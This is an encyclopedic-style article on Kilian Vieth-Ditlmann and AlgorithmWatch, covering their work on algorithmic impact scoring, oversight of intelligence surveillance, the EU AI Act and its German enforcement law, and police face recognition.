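# Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann and AlgorithmWatch on the EU AI Act and fundamental rights

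## Vieth-Ditlmann's career and his earlier work on algorithms and surveillance

Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann is head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich. He works mainly on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, prepare or recommend decisions about people. ADM includes both software that learns from data and software that follows rules written by a programmer. A job centre uses ADM when it scores unemployed people, as does a police force when it uses a program to suggest where to patrol. He and AlgorithmWatch have tried to influence the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and its enforcement in Germany. They have also campaigned on police software and on a public register of the AI that authorities use. Before that, he spent several years on the related problem of how a democracy can supervise intelligence services that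 work in secret.

### AlgorithmWatch and the path there

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Zweig started AlgorithmWatch as an initiative that later became a non-profit company. Spielkamp is its executive director. The organisation does both research and advocacy, so its studies come from a participant in the debate. CPDP's *Matthias Spielkamp*, a speaker profile for a privacy conference, describes the organisation's aim as AI that strengthens justice, human rights, democracy and sustainability "instead of surveillance, control and punishment".

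Vieth-Ditlmann earned a double master's degree in political science and European affairs from the Free University Berlin and Sciences Po in Paris. According to reframetech's *Kilian Vieth*, an early biography, he then worked on political campaigns for a Berlin communications consultancy and on research projects at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights, part of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). He next joined the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank on technology and society now called interface. There he managed the European Intelligence Oversight Network, where officials who supervise intelligence services regularly share their experience. His profile on about:intel, a discussion forum on surveillance, also lists work on an index of intelligence oversight and a database of surveillance law. His publications up to 2019 are under the name Kilian Vieth.

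Vieth-Ditlmann was still at SNV in November 2021, and by May 2024 he was speaking for AlgorithmWatch before the Bundestag, the German parliament. His AlgorithmWatch staff page doesn't list a starting date. AlgorithmWatch's work from before late 2021 therefore can't be credited to him, and its work from the following two years can be credited to him only if it carries his byline.

His current job also covers the sustainability of AI. AlgorithmWatch worked on this in SustAIn, a project with the Institute for Ecological Economy Research and a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. AlgorithmWatch's *AI and the Challenge of Sustainability* presents an issue of the project's magazine that compares the resources AI consumes with those it saves.

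### "Teilhabe, ausgerechnet"

In June 2017 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, published the discussion paper *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* (Vieth and Wagner, 2017). Algorithmic processes were spreading into so many parts of life that nobody could examine them all closely, so *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* proposed a scoring method for deciding which to examine first. An English edition, *Calculated participation*, followed in August.

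The German word *Teilhabe* has a broader meaning than the English "participation". Vieth and Wagner use it to mean both an equal part in political decisions and a fair share in social, cultural and economic life, including housing, health care, education, work and leisure. Teilhabe requires a minimum of material means, and they hold the state and the community responsible for enabling people to use their opportunities.

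The method begins with two filters, which require that a process be digital and that it evaluate people or characteristics attributed to them. Spell checkers and software that assigns lifts to floors fail the second filter. A process that passes both receives zero to two points on each of seven criteria, in half-point steps. The paper's formula multiplies the sum of the seven scores by the two filters (each worth 0 or 1), so the result lies between 0 and 14.

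Vieth and Wagner examine several cases, including predictive policing and telematics insurance. In predictive policing, a program uses data on recent crimes to forecast where the next are likely, and the police send patrols there. The method is based on the finding that one burglary raises the odds of another nearby. In telematics insurance, an app reports how a young driver drives, and the insurer gives careful drivers a discount.

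| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Predictive policing | Telematics insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | How powerful is the operator, and does it have rivals? | 2 | 0 |
| Dependency | Can people do without the process or switch to another? | 2 | 0.5 |
| Self-determination | Does a human still really decide? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adaptation | Do people change their behaviour to suit it? | 1 | 1 |
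| Reach | How many people does it affect? | 1 | 0 |
| System change | Does it alter the principles of its surroundings? | 2 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | Could it put groups at a disadvantage? | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **10.5** | **2.5** |

The police score high on competition because the state has a monopoly on force, so people cannot choose another provider. The insurance scheme, by contrast, was voluntary, open only to novice drivers, and one offer among several. The total measures how much a process could affect Teilhabe, for better or worse. Predictive policing gets two points for discrimination because it might reduce it or deepen it.

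Vieth and Wagner score some criteria generously. They give two points for dependency because everyone needs public safety, but the criterion concerns the process itself and what could replace it. As they point out, human analysts used statistics to find crime hotspots long before the software existed. A zero for dependency would lower the total to 8.5, still more than the 7.5 they give to platform work, where an app assigns and rates jobs.

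The filter is a bigger problem. Precobs, a program in use in Germany at the time, analyzed the time of a burglary, the loot, the type of building and how the burglar got in. It is debatable whether that amounts to evaluating people. A strict assessor would decide it doesn't and reach a score of zero rather than Vieth and Wagner's 10.5, because the filters multiply everything else.

The tool also gives a system a lower score when outsiders know less about it, which is awkward because the tool is for deciding what to investigate. A criterion that the assessor cannot judge counts as zero, and platform work gets no points for reach for this reason.

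Vieth and Wagner's score ranks processes against each other. They reject fixed thresholds, such as treating everything above six points as relevant. They recommend that standards and scrutiny rise with the potential impact, and that whoever uses such a process state its objectives openly. They also suggest that people from different backgrounds score the same system and then discuss where they disagree.

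They also do not oppose ADM as such. They praise a Chicago programme that used 2.5 million blood test results and 120,000 building inspections to rank buildings by the risk of lead poisoning in children, so that inspectors could visit the most dangerous ones first. They add that renovating all the buildings would be even better, but money was short. They are more wary of a Polish system that used data such as age, gender, disability and family status to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with its own employment programme. They want close monitoring and continuous evaluation for that kind of use.

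### Oversight of the intelligence services

At SNV, Vieth-Ditlmann turned to bulk surveillance, a field outsiders know even less about. An intelligence service taps whole streams of communications, for instance from a fibre-optic cable, and picks out what it wants with search terms such as phone numbers or email addresses, whereas a classic wiretap starts from a suspect. Most people whose messages are intercepted this way never learn of it and so cannot complain. Specialised bodies therefore have to check the services, and most of his publications from these years, written with his SNV colleague Thorsten Wetzling, deal with what those bodies need.

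The first large study was a comparison of countries, *Upping the Ante on Bulk Surveillance* (Wetzling and Vieth, 2018). It observes that courts keep finding fault with intelligence laws and demanding better oversight, but will not design the institutions to provide it. The compendium, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation published in November 2018 and also issued in German as *Massenüberwachung bändigen*, collects good legal safeguards and oversight practices from different countries for legislators to borrow. These examples answer the objection that a safeguard is impossible in practice, but they cannot establish that it would work as well under another country's law. A later book chapter by the two, summarised in GUARDINT's *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance*, follows surveillance through eight phases: strategic planning, the application for a warrant, authorisation, collection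 and filtering, data processing, analysis, review, and reporting. The division is useful because a failure in one phase can undo good work in another, as when a judge approves a warrant but the filter lets through data it should have removed.

*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, November 2019) discusses the leaking filter, among other problems. The think tank's publication page lists only Vieth-Ditlmann, but the report itself names both authors. They complained that the intelligence services work with enormous databases while many overseers still work with paper. They suspected that most European countries' spending on expanding oversight was less than one per cent of their spending on intelligence, but admitted that the figures are hard to establish.

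The report proposes seven tools, most of which depend on direct access, meaning that overseers can log into an intelligence service's systems and pull out the data they choose. Vieth and Wetzling found such access in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland. Two of the German oversight bodies, the commission that approves domestic interception and the federal data protection authority, did not have it.

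A filter test checks whether an intelligence service has removed data it may not keep. Suppose the law forbids a foreign intelligence service to keep domestic calls, so the service filters them out. Overseers normally have to trust the service that the filter works. With direct access, they could run a small program over the stored data to look for phone numbers with the domestic country code. None should be there, so each hit points to a possible error. The overseers could also search for the numbers of protected people, such as lawyers, without telling the service which numbers they had chosen.

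A check on country codes would miss a citizen living abroad with a foreign number, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Vieth and Wetzling suggest starting with such simple yes-or-no tests and moving on to the harder categories.

Other tools would search log files, the automatic records of who used a database and when, for odd patterns of use or deletion. The paper acknowledges a large risk of false alarms, which could overwhelm a small office. It also addresses the objection that overseers would duplicate checks the services already run on themselves. It replies that some of those internal checks have performed badly or been ignored, and that relying on them alone is the greater danger. The tools are meant to supplement human inspectors, who would still read files and question staff.

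In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of private communication and press freedom also binds the German state when it spies on foreigners abroad. The Bundestag responded in March 2021 with a new law for the foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND). The law took effect in January 2022. *Caught in the Act?* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling, 2021) examines it clause by clause.

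Its central safeguard is advance approval by judges. The president of the BND signs a warrant for bulk interception, which may cover a whole topic and a region. The warrant then goes to the Independent Control Council, a new body with six federal judges who serve a single twelve-year term. Three of them check whether the warrant is lawful, and it expires if they reject it.

The weak point is that the judges can approve a warrant that doesn't list the individual search terms, which determine whose messages the BND picks out. Terms aimed at certain protected groups, including EU citizens, journalists and lawyers, need prior approval, but most others do not. A second branch of the council can inspect those other terms at random afterwards, but the BND is not legally required to keep them, so a term used for a few days may be gone before anyone checks. If that branch finds something unlawful,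 it complains first to the BND, then to the Federal Chancellery and finally to the council's judges, but the law does not specify what follows from the judges' decision.

Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling thought the reform put Germany among the few democracies with comprehensive legislation on bulk powers, and that its rules on passing data to foreign services were probably among the most detailed anywhere. But they judged that parliament had missed its chance to go further. They wanted the council to be able to stop unlawful collection and order the destruction of data, to hear a lawyer argue against the BND's warrant applications, and to report to the public. They also wanted metadata (who contacted whom, and when) to have the same protection as the content of messages. They call their assessment subjective, and it concerns the law as it stood in 2021. Interface's staff page *Dr. Thorsten Wetzling*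 lists another joint paper in favour of a wider mandate for the council.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act does not cover this kind of intelligence work, because it exempts systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Police forces and welfare offices have no such general exemption. The Act also does not cover all ADM. It applies to systems that infer their outputs from data or encoded knowledge, but not to simple software that only carries out rules a person has written.

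Like Vieth and Wagner's score, the Act sorts systems largely by what people use them for, though with fixed lists in place of points.

- **Prohibited:** a short list of practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time face recognition by police in public places.
- **High-risk:** AI in listed fields such as policing, migration, employment, education and access to benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A listed system can escape the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people.
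- **Other:** mostly free of special duties, apart from transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. General-purpose models have a chapter of their own.

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, check its data, document the system, design it so that humans can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the rules before selling it. The deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs. Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most of the listed systems, and register their use.

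The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the original text, the high-risk rules would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing those two dates in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates would depend on whether technical standards were ready, but would be no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The 2024 text alone is therefore not a reliable guide to when the high-risk duties bind an authority.

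## What AlgorithmWatch wanted from the AI Act and its enforcement in Germany

During the negotiations over the AI Act, AlgorithmWatch worked in a coalition of digital rights, human rights and social justice groups, and it made most of its demands in joint statements. Organisations rather than individuals signed these, so they are not evidence of what Vieth-Ditlmann himself thought. He gave his own views on enforcing the Act when he testified before the Bundestag in May 2024.

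### The negotiations of 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product safety law that placed most duties on providers. Vieth-Ditlmann later told the Bundestag that AlgorithmWatch had argued from the start that risk arises from how a system is used, not from the system as such. A provider cannot know everything a welfare office will do with its software, so the coalition wanted duties for deployers too.

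AlgorithmWatch's main proposal was the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer examines whom a system could harm, and how, before using it. In November 2021, the joint statement that AlgorithmWatch published as *EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* demanded that every deployer of a high-risk system carry out and publish such an assessment. AlgorithmWatch, the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and seven other groups then turned the demand into a draft amendment in a paper based on the statement. For the final round of talks, AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked for public and private deployers to carry out an assessment before each deployment, with civil society and affected people taking part.

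Article 27 of the Act contains a narrower version. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act.

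The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to carry out an assessment under Article 27. Deployers also do not have to consult anyone outside their organisation, a weakness that critics raised in Computer Weekly. Public authorities publish only a summary of the assessment in an EU database, and police, migration and border authorities register in a closed section that omits even the summary.

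The coalition also wanted a separate section of the Act on the rights of affected people, and got some of what it asked for. Under Article 85 anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, and under Article 86 people can demand an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. In spring 2024 the coalition compared the final text with its demands, and AlgorithmWatch published the result as *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*. The copy from Amnesty International (2024) says that the right to complain exists but "lacks teeth". Article 85 only obliges the authority to take a complaint into account, and does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Organisations can complain too, so AlgorithmWatch could complain in its own name about a police system. According to Computer Weekly, however, an organisation can act on behalf of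 a group of victims only where consumer rights are at stake, so it could represent people with bad credit scores but not protesters whom the police had identified by their faces.

Two further disputes concerned exemptions from the Act's rules. The Commission's proposal classed every system in a listed use as high-risk, but Parliament and the member states added an exemption. Amnesty International (2023) published an open letter objecting that companies and authorities could now decide for themselves that the strict rules did not apply to them. Over 115 organisations made the same case in EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). The exemption stayed in Article 6(3) of the 2024 text, but a provider that uses it must document its reasons and register the system, and Article 80 allows the authority to overrule the provider. The provider still makes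 the first decision, so the safeguard depends on the authority having enough staff to check.

The coalition also opposed a blanket exemption for national security, which the member states had added, but the exemption stayed in the Act as Article 2(3). Its one real limit is that it covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so a system that a police force also uses for ordinary crime falls under the Act.

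### The hearing of May 2024

On 15 May 2024, six days before the member states were due to give the AI Act their final approval, the Bundestag's digital committee heard from eight experts and a Commission official about how much room the Act left to national lawmakers. Vieth-Ditlmann, then deputy head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, attended at the suggestion of the left-wing party Die Linke, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). One of his three points was about supervision. The other two, on a register of government AI and a ban on biometric identification, are covered in the two later cases.

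According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), he argued that a market surveillance authority needs many kinds of expertise because AI already affects every area of life. He proposed an effective complaints procedure, a broad list of bodies the authority could consult on complaints, and an independent advisory board to support the authority. Someone who suspected a welfare office's software of discrimination would then complain to one authority, which could consult specialists in discrimination.

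Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations backed much of this. She asked for a single contact point that would stay responsible for a complaint until the end, to spare people "Behörden-Ping-Pong" (being sent from one authority to the next). She wanted to model the board on the one Germany had created to supervise online platforms under its Digital Services Act, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz.

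Nicole Büttner-Thiel, deputy chair of the German start-up association, was worried about a patchwork of national rules, because start-ups usually aim at the whole European market. She wanted Germany to use few of its national options. She also asked what would happen if two or three authorities had a say and disagreed. Her first worry hardly applies to an advisory board, which would not impose requirements on products. Kilian Groß, the Commission official, made a similar distinction when he explained that member states may regulate the use of AI but not its access to the market. Her second worry is a better objection to Vieth-Ditlmann's plan, because each additional body that an authority consults can delay a case. One way to limit the delay would be to set a deadline for consultation and have one authority make the decision.

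Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, thought the Act unnecessary because existing law covers AI. He did not want data protection or consumer protection officials to enforce it because he feared for Germany's competitiveness, and he suggested that lawmakers be ready to repeal it. Data protection and discrimination law do apply to AI, as he says, but people can use those laws only if they know that software played a part in a decision, and AlgorithmWatch later stressed how rarely they can tell.

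David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, pointed out that Germany's constitution keeps federal and state administration apart. In his view, parliament could give supervision to a federal authority or leave it to the states, but could not set up a federal competence centre that works with the states' sectoral authorities, because that would be *Mischverwaltung*, an unlawful mixture of the two administrations. He favoured a central federal authority. He noted that another lawyer, Mario Martini, thought such an authority would need a treaty with the states, because it might end up supervising how state authorities use AI. Their disagreement is about who makes decisions, so it does not rule out a board or outside bodies that only advise.

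The committee's chair, Tabea Rößner, asked Groß about the advisory board. He left the decision to the member states but said the Act already creates an advisory forum for civil society and a scientific panel at EU level, which the Commission thinks should cover the need. They are a poor substitute for what Vieth-Ditlmann wanted, because the forum advises EU bodies and has no role in how a German authority handles complaints. Nobody on the committee asked Vieth-Ditlmann about supervision, so he did not answer any of these objections.

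### From the first draft to the KI-MIG

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany missed the deadline. A first bill had lapsed with the previous parliament, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, and the new digital ministry presented its draft only on 11 September 2025. The draft gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways.

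AlgorithmWatch's responses came from Vieth-Ditlmann's colleague Pia Sombetzki. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, Sombetzki (2025) welcomed a central contact point but noted that, because of the delay, there was still no authority to receive complaints about breaches of the Act's prohibitions, which had applied since February 2025. She also returned to Vieth-Ditlmann's points from 2024, including one about the advisory board, which the draft left out.

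The cabinet adopted a revised bill on 11 February 2026. For the Bundestag's hearing in March, Sombetzki (2026) updated her statement, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, and found that the bill had become worse in some respects. A version from August 2025 had planned 99.7 posts and 9.79 million euros a year in staff costs for the new tasks, while the revised bill planned 33.2 posts and 3.68 million euros. It also dropped the promise of an "accessible, user-friendly" complaints system.

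The bill now contained a general duty to involve civil society, which she considered too vague. The board she wanted would have had the right to question authorities, read reports from the test environments where companies try out AI under supervision, commission studies and set its own rules of procedure. It would have had a budget and met in public.

Business was more satisfied, and the KI Bundesverband, the AI industry association, welcomed the single contact point in its *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), a press release from the digital industry's association, announced that the Bundestag would vote on the evening of 11 June. Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, approved the law in July after a call for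 a mediation committee failed. The law, known as the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026.

The table sets Sombetzki's main demands of March 2026 beside the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

| Demand | Result in the KI-MIG |
|---|---|
| Data protection authorities supervise the state's most sensitive uses of AI | Not met. A chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur does (§§ 2 and 4) |
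| Advisory board with its own rights and budget | Not met. A coordination centre must involve civil society regularly (§ 5) |
| Accessible and user-friendly complaints system | Met (§ 8) |
| One contact for the whole complaint | Not met. The complainant learns which authority has received it (§ 8) |
| The federal anti-discrimination agency on the list of authorities to involve | Not met. The list has data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities (§ 9) |
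| Mandatory register of AI in federal authorities | Not met |

The lost wording on complaints is back in the law, though that does not prove Sombetzki's statement was the reason. Part of Vieth-Ditlmann's idea of involving outside bodies in complaints also remains. Article 77 of the Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documents about high-risk systems and request technical tests, and the Bundesnetzagentur must forward them any complaint that also falls within their remit.

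The coordination centre resembles the arrangement that Roth-Isigkeit had called unconstitutional. The KI-MIG is meant to avoid the problem by keeping the centre's powers weak. The centre helps other authorities with difficult decisions when they ask and works towards uniform answers to legal questions, but it cannot give the states orders.

### The independent chamber

AlgorithmWatch disagreed most sharply with the government over who should supervise AI in policing, migration, border control, the courts and elections. The KI-MIG gives this task to a chamber made up of the president and two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. They decide by majority, must not take instructions from anyone, and report to the Bundestag every year.

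Sombetzki doubted their independence and their expertise. The federal government makes the final decision on who leads the Bundesnetzagentur, whereas the Bundestag elects the federal data protection commissioner, who has a separate budget. One of the vice-presidents was responsible only for energy. An expert at a Science Media Center briefing thought the chamber might breach EU law, because the Act assigns these fields to data protection authorities.

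The Act is less strict than that, because Article 74(8) also allows another authority that meets the conditions an EU directive sets for data protection authorities in policing. The directive lets governments appoint the members, so Sombetzki's point about appointments is more political than legal. But the directive also requires members to have experience and skills, particularly in data protection, and the authority to have a separate public budget. The KI-MIG sets no qualifications for the chamber's members and has them draw on the Bundesnetzagentur's staff and funds. These are the weakest points in the government's solution, and a court might well have to decide whether it meets the directive's conditions.

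One argument for the Bundesnetzagentur is that a single chamber there avoids regional differences in how companies that supply AI to the police are supervised. At the 2024 hearing, Robert Kilian, a board member of the AI industry association, said founders found data protection supervision much more intensive in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich. The argument does not apply to federal authorities, which already answer to a single data protection commissioner.

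The chamber is also limited to federal bodies, such as the Federal Police. Each state decides who supervises its own authorities' use of AI, and most German police officers work for the states.

### A complaint about a public authority

Suppose an asylum seeker believes the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees rejected her application partly because of faulty software. The Act lists systems that help examine asylum applications as high-risk, so once the high-risk rules apply, the office must tell her that it uses such a system.

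1. She complains to the Bundesnetzagentur, the central complaints office. Its system has to be easy to use, but it is meant for complaints that are sufficiently precise and come with reasons, which is difficult for someone who cannot see how the software works.
2. The complaints office passes the case to the chamber and tells her so. If the case also concerns personal data, the federal data protection commissioner receives it as well.
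3. The chamber investigates. It can demand documents and carry out inspections, with some limits for classified material.
4. If it finds a breach, it informs the ministry that oversees the migration office and lets it comment before taking any measures. It can skip this step in an emergency, but not when the authority concerned is a law enforcement body.
5. The chamber can then order the office to correct the fault or stop using the system. It cannot fine the office, because the KI-MIG rules out fines against public authorities.

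The KI-MIG does not require the chamber to tell her what it found. The chamber's decision also does not overturn the rejection of her application, which she has to challenge separately in court.

The ban on fining public bodies also weakens the impact assessment requirement. Failing to carry out an assessment can bring a fine of up to 50,000 euros, but Article 27 is aimed mainly at public bodies, which cannot be fined. In practice, banks, insurers and private providers of public services face the fine.

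The route a complaint takes depends on the authority it concerns. If it concerned a state police force, the Bundesnetzagentur would forward it to whichever body that state had chosen. If it concerned AI that a federal tax authority uses to administer taxes, the Bundesnetzagentur could act only with the finance ministry's consent. If the two did not agree in time, the case would pass to the ministry, which would then be supervising its own tax administration.

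The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) took up its new roles on the day the law came into force. Its president, Klaus Müller, promised to protect basic rights and called the agency an "enabler" for companies that work with AI. How much the chamber has to enforce at first depends on when the high-risk rules start, which the Commission had proposed to postpone in its Digital Omnibus. Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* objects that the package would leave people without timely protection from high-risk systems. The chamber's first report to the Bundestag, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. The government must evaluate the new structure by the end of January 2028, and a second evaluation, due by July 2029, must consider the views of civil society organisations.

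## Police face recognition and data analysis software

At the 2024 hearing, Vieth-Ditlmann also asked the Bundestag for a complete ban on remote biometric identification. This means any method of identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, voice or gait with stored data. In September 2026 the Bundestag instead allowed the Federal Police to identify people in real time under certain conditions, and it is considering bills that would let investigators search the internet for a face.

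### What the AI Act allows

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the police from identifying people in real time in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may do so to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law to use them, and in other member states the ban on real-time use by police is complete.

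The AI Act classifies retrospective identification, from recordings, only as high-risk. When police use it to look for a suspect, Article 26(10) requires them to request approval within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. They may not use it in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Member states may pass stricter laws on both kinds of identification.

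The Commission's 2021 proposal already combined a ban on real-time identification with exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to delete the exceptions and to allow retrospective identification only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval, but the member states got the exceptions back in the final talks. Germany's governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to have EU law rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief*, an open letter to members of the Bundestag, asked them to make up for the failure in Brussels with a national ban. Vieth-Ditlmann asked for the same.

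In a statement to parliament, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte recommends a ban on both real-time and retrospective matching, but concedes that a ban in federal data protection law would bind state authorities only in part. It would cover state police when they prosecute crimes, but not fully when they try to prevent them. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation told the Bundestag hearing that the Act also leaves private operators' use of biometric identification to the member states, and she wanted Germany to prohibit that too.

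### The argument for a ban without exceptions

In 2024, Vieth-Ditlmann argued partly that people need anonymity to exercise other rights. People who go to a demonstration or an addiction clinic rely on being unknown to most of those who see them. Nobody is fully anonymous in the street, since a neighbour may recognise a few people and a police officer may ask for someone's papers, but software can check everyone who passes a camera. Demonstrators also cannot protect themselves by covering their faces, because German assembly law generally forbids them to do so to avoid identification. The argument is strong against permanent or widespread use but weaker against a search for one abducted child at one railway station.

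He also argued that the prospect of identification deters people from using their rights, which is hard to prove. When he returned to this claim two years later with Sombetzki, they gave no measurements of how people behave. They relied on the Constitutional Court, whose case law aims to prevent the intimidation that arises when people cannot tell who has their data. Hesse, which already has a law on real-time identification, provides a more concrete example. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the grounds for a lawsuit against that law, says that the plaintiffs sit on the board of an advice centre whose clients could be frightened away. This is the plaintiffs' own account, but it identifies a group with a reason to avoid the cameras.

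He also raised discrimination. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 with a wanted person. The police would get 100 false alarms, perhaps without a single correct match. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups, members of those groups will be stopped more often for no reason. This is a good argument against using poor software, but it does not by itself support a permanent ban, because developers could reduce the errors. Perfect software would make the loss of anonymity worse. The case for a ban without exceptions therefore depends more on anonymity and deterrence than on discrimination.

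Finally, he saw no sound distinction between real-time and retrospective use. A paper printed by the Bundestag in 2026 makes the related criticism that the boundary is unclear and leaves extra room for mass surveillance. The Act counts short delays as real time so that police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a minute, but it doesn't specify how long a delay can be. The more serious problem is that recordings can reveal more than a live camera. With a month of footage, the police could work out whom someone met and which meetings they attended, including meetings that nobody thought suspicious at the time.

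The distinction between real-time and retrospective use still makes some sense, because a retrospective search usually begins with a known crime and a judge has time to examine the request. But Vieth-Ditlmann's point shows that retrospective use needs safeguards at least as strict as those for real-time use. Whether both should be banned depends on how valuable the exceptions are.

### The security case

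The best argument for the exceptions is that a complete ban would apply even when the police know whose life is in danger and have a recent photo. Officers cannot watch hundreds of cameras and compare every face, and a judge can limit the search to a place and a few hours. Opponents reply that the software has to scan everybody to find one person, and that the police need permanent cameras and software, installed before any emergency, for an occasional benefit.

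The disagreement is largely about whether legal limits last. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann point out that lawmakers regularly extend the list of offences in the Code of Criminal Procedure on which such limits often depend. According to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, the interior committee also expanded the government's bill for the new Federal Police Act, adding real-time biometric recognition and software that searches video footage for weapons or conspicuous movements. The act limits biometric recognition to cases such as an urgent danger to life or a search for certain missing people, and normally requires a judge's order. The Bundestag passed the law on 25 September 2026 by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat agreed.

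Police representatives do not all want the same powers. The detectives' association, Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter, rejects face recognition in public spaces, according to its lobby register entry, *Biometrische Abgleiche mit Bilddaten aus dem Internet sollen ermöglicht werden* (2025). It does want police to be able to search for faces online in cases of organised and serious crime, such as those involving images of child abuse. In such a case, a photo of an unknown abuser may be the only lead, and a match could identify them. The argument for these searches is stronger than the argument for watching a public square, because the police begin with evidence of a particular crime.

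### Searching the internet for a face

The German government first tried to introduce such searches in 2024, after several terrorist attacks. Its security package would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and prosecutors match biometric data with publicly accessible material online. According to an expert statement to the Bundestag, this contradicted the AI Act. The plan failed in the Bundesrat, and the coalition broke up before it could try again.

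The next government returned to the idea, and in March 2026 the interior and justice ministries published new drafts. They would allow the police to search for a person's identity or whereabouts, and to investigate crimes and avert dangers. A new section 98d of the Code of Criminal Procedure would cover witnesses as well as suspects. The migration office could search for asylum seekers who have no valid passport, if it needs to establish their identity or nationality. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* warns of false matches in these asylum searches, which could make a true account of someone's origins look like a lie.

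In their statement of 2 April, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) called on the government to withdraw the drafts and prohibit biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies. They argue that the searches would affect everyone whose face or voice is online, including in pictures of protests, church services and children's birthday parties. They think the mere possibility of collecting such private material already puts people under pressure, even though the drafts would require the police to delete it.

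Their technical argument runs as follows:

1. A computer cannot search the internet for a face directly. Someone first has to collect the images.
2. An AI system then has to extract a biometric pattern from each face, a set of measurements that it can compare with others.
3. This takes too much work to start afresh for each search, so the patterns have to be stored in a database.
4. Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping (automatic copying) of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage.

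For the third step they rely on an expert opinion that AlgorithmWatch commissioned from Dirk Lewandowski, an information scientist in Hamburg. His *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?* (2025) examines whether police could match surveillance images with online photos without a database. According to heise online's *Study*, he concludes that software without one can only compare two image files at a time. It would have to repeat this for every picture on the web, which he calls "only theoretically possible". The face search engine PimEyes avoids the problem by storing a template of each face in advance.

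By a rough calculation, searching a billion photos would take more than eleven days if a system could fetch and analyse 1,000 of them a second. The drafts would require the police to delete unneeded data straight after the search, so they would have to start again for the next suspect.

Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann also cite the Bundestag's research service, which reached the same conclusion. Its analysis lists Lewandowski's opinion as a source, so the two are not fully independent. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann go slightly further than Lewandowski in calling a search without a database technically unfeasible. The difference hardly matters for a police force with many cases.

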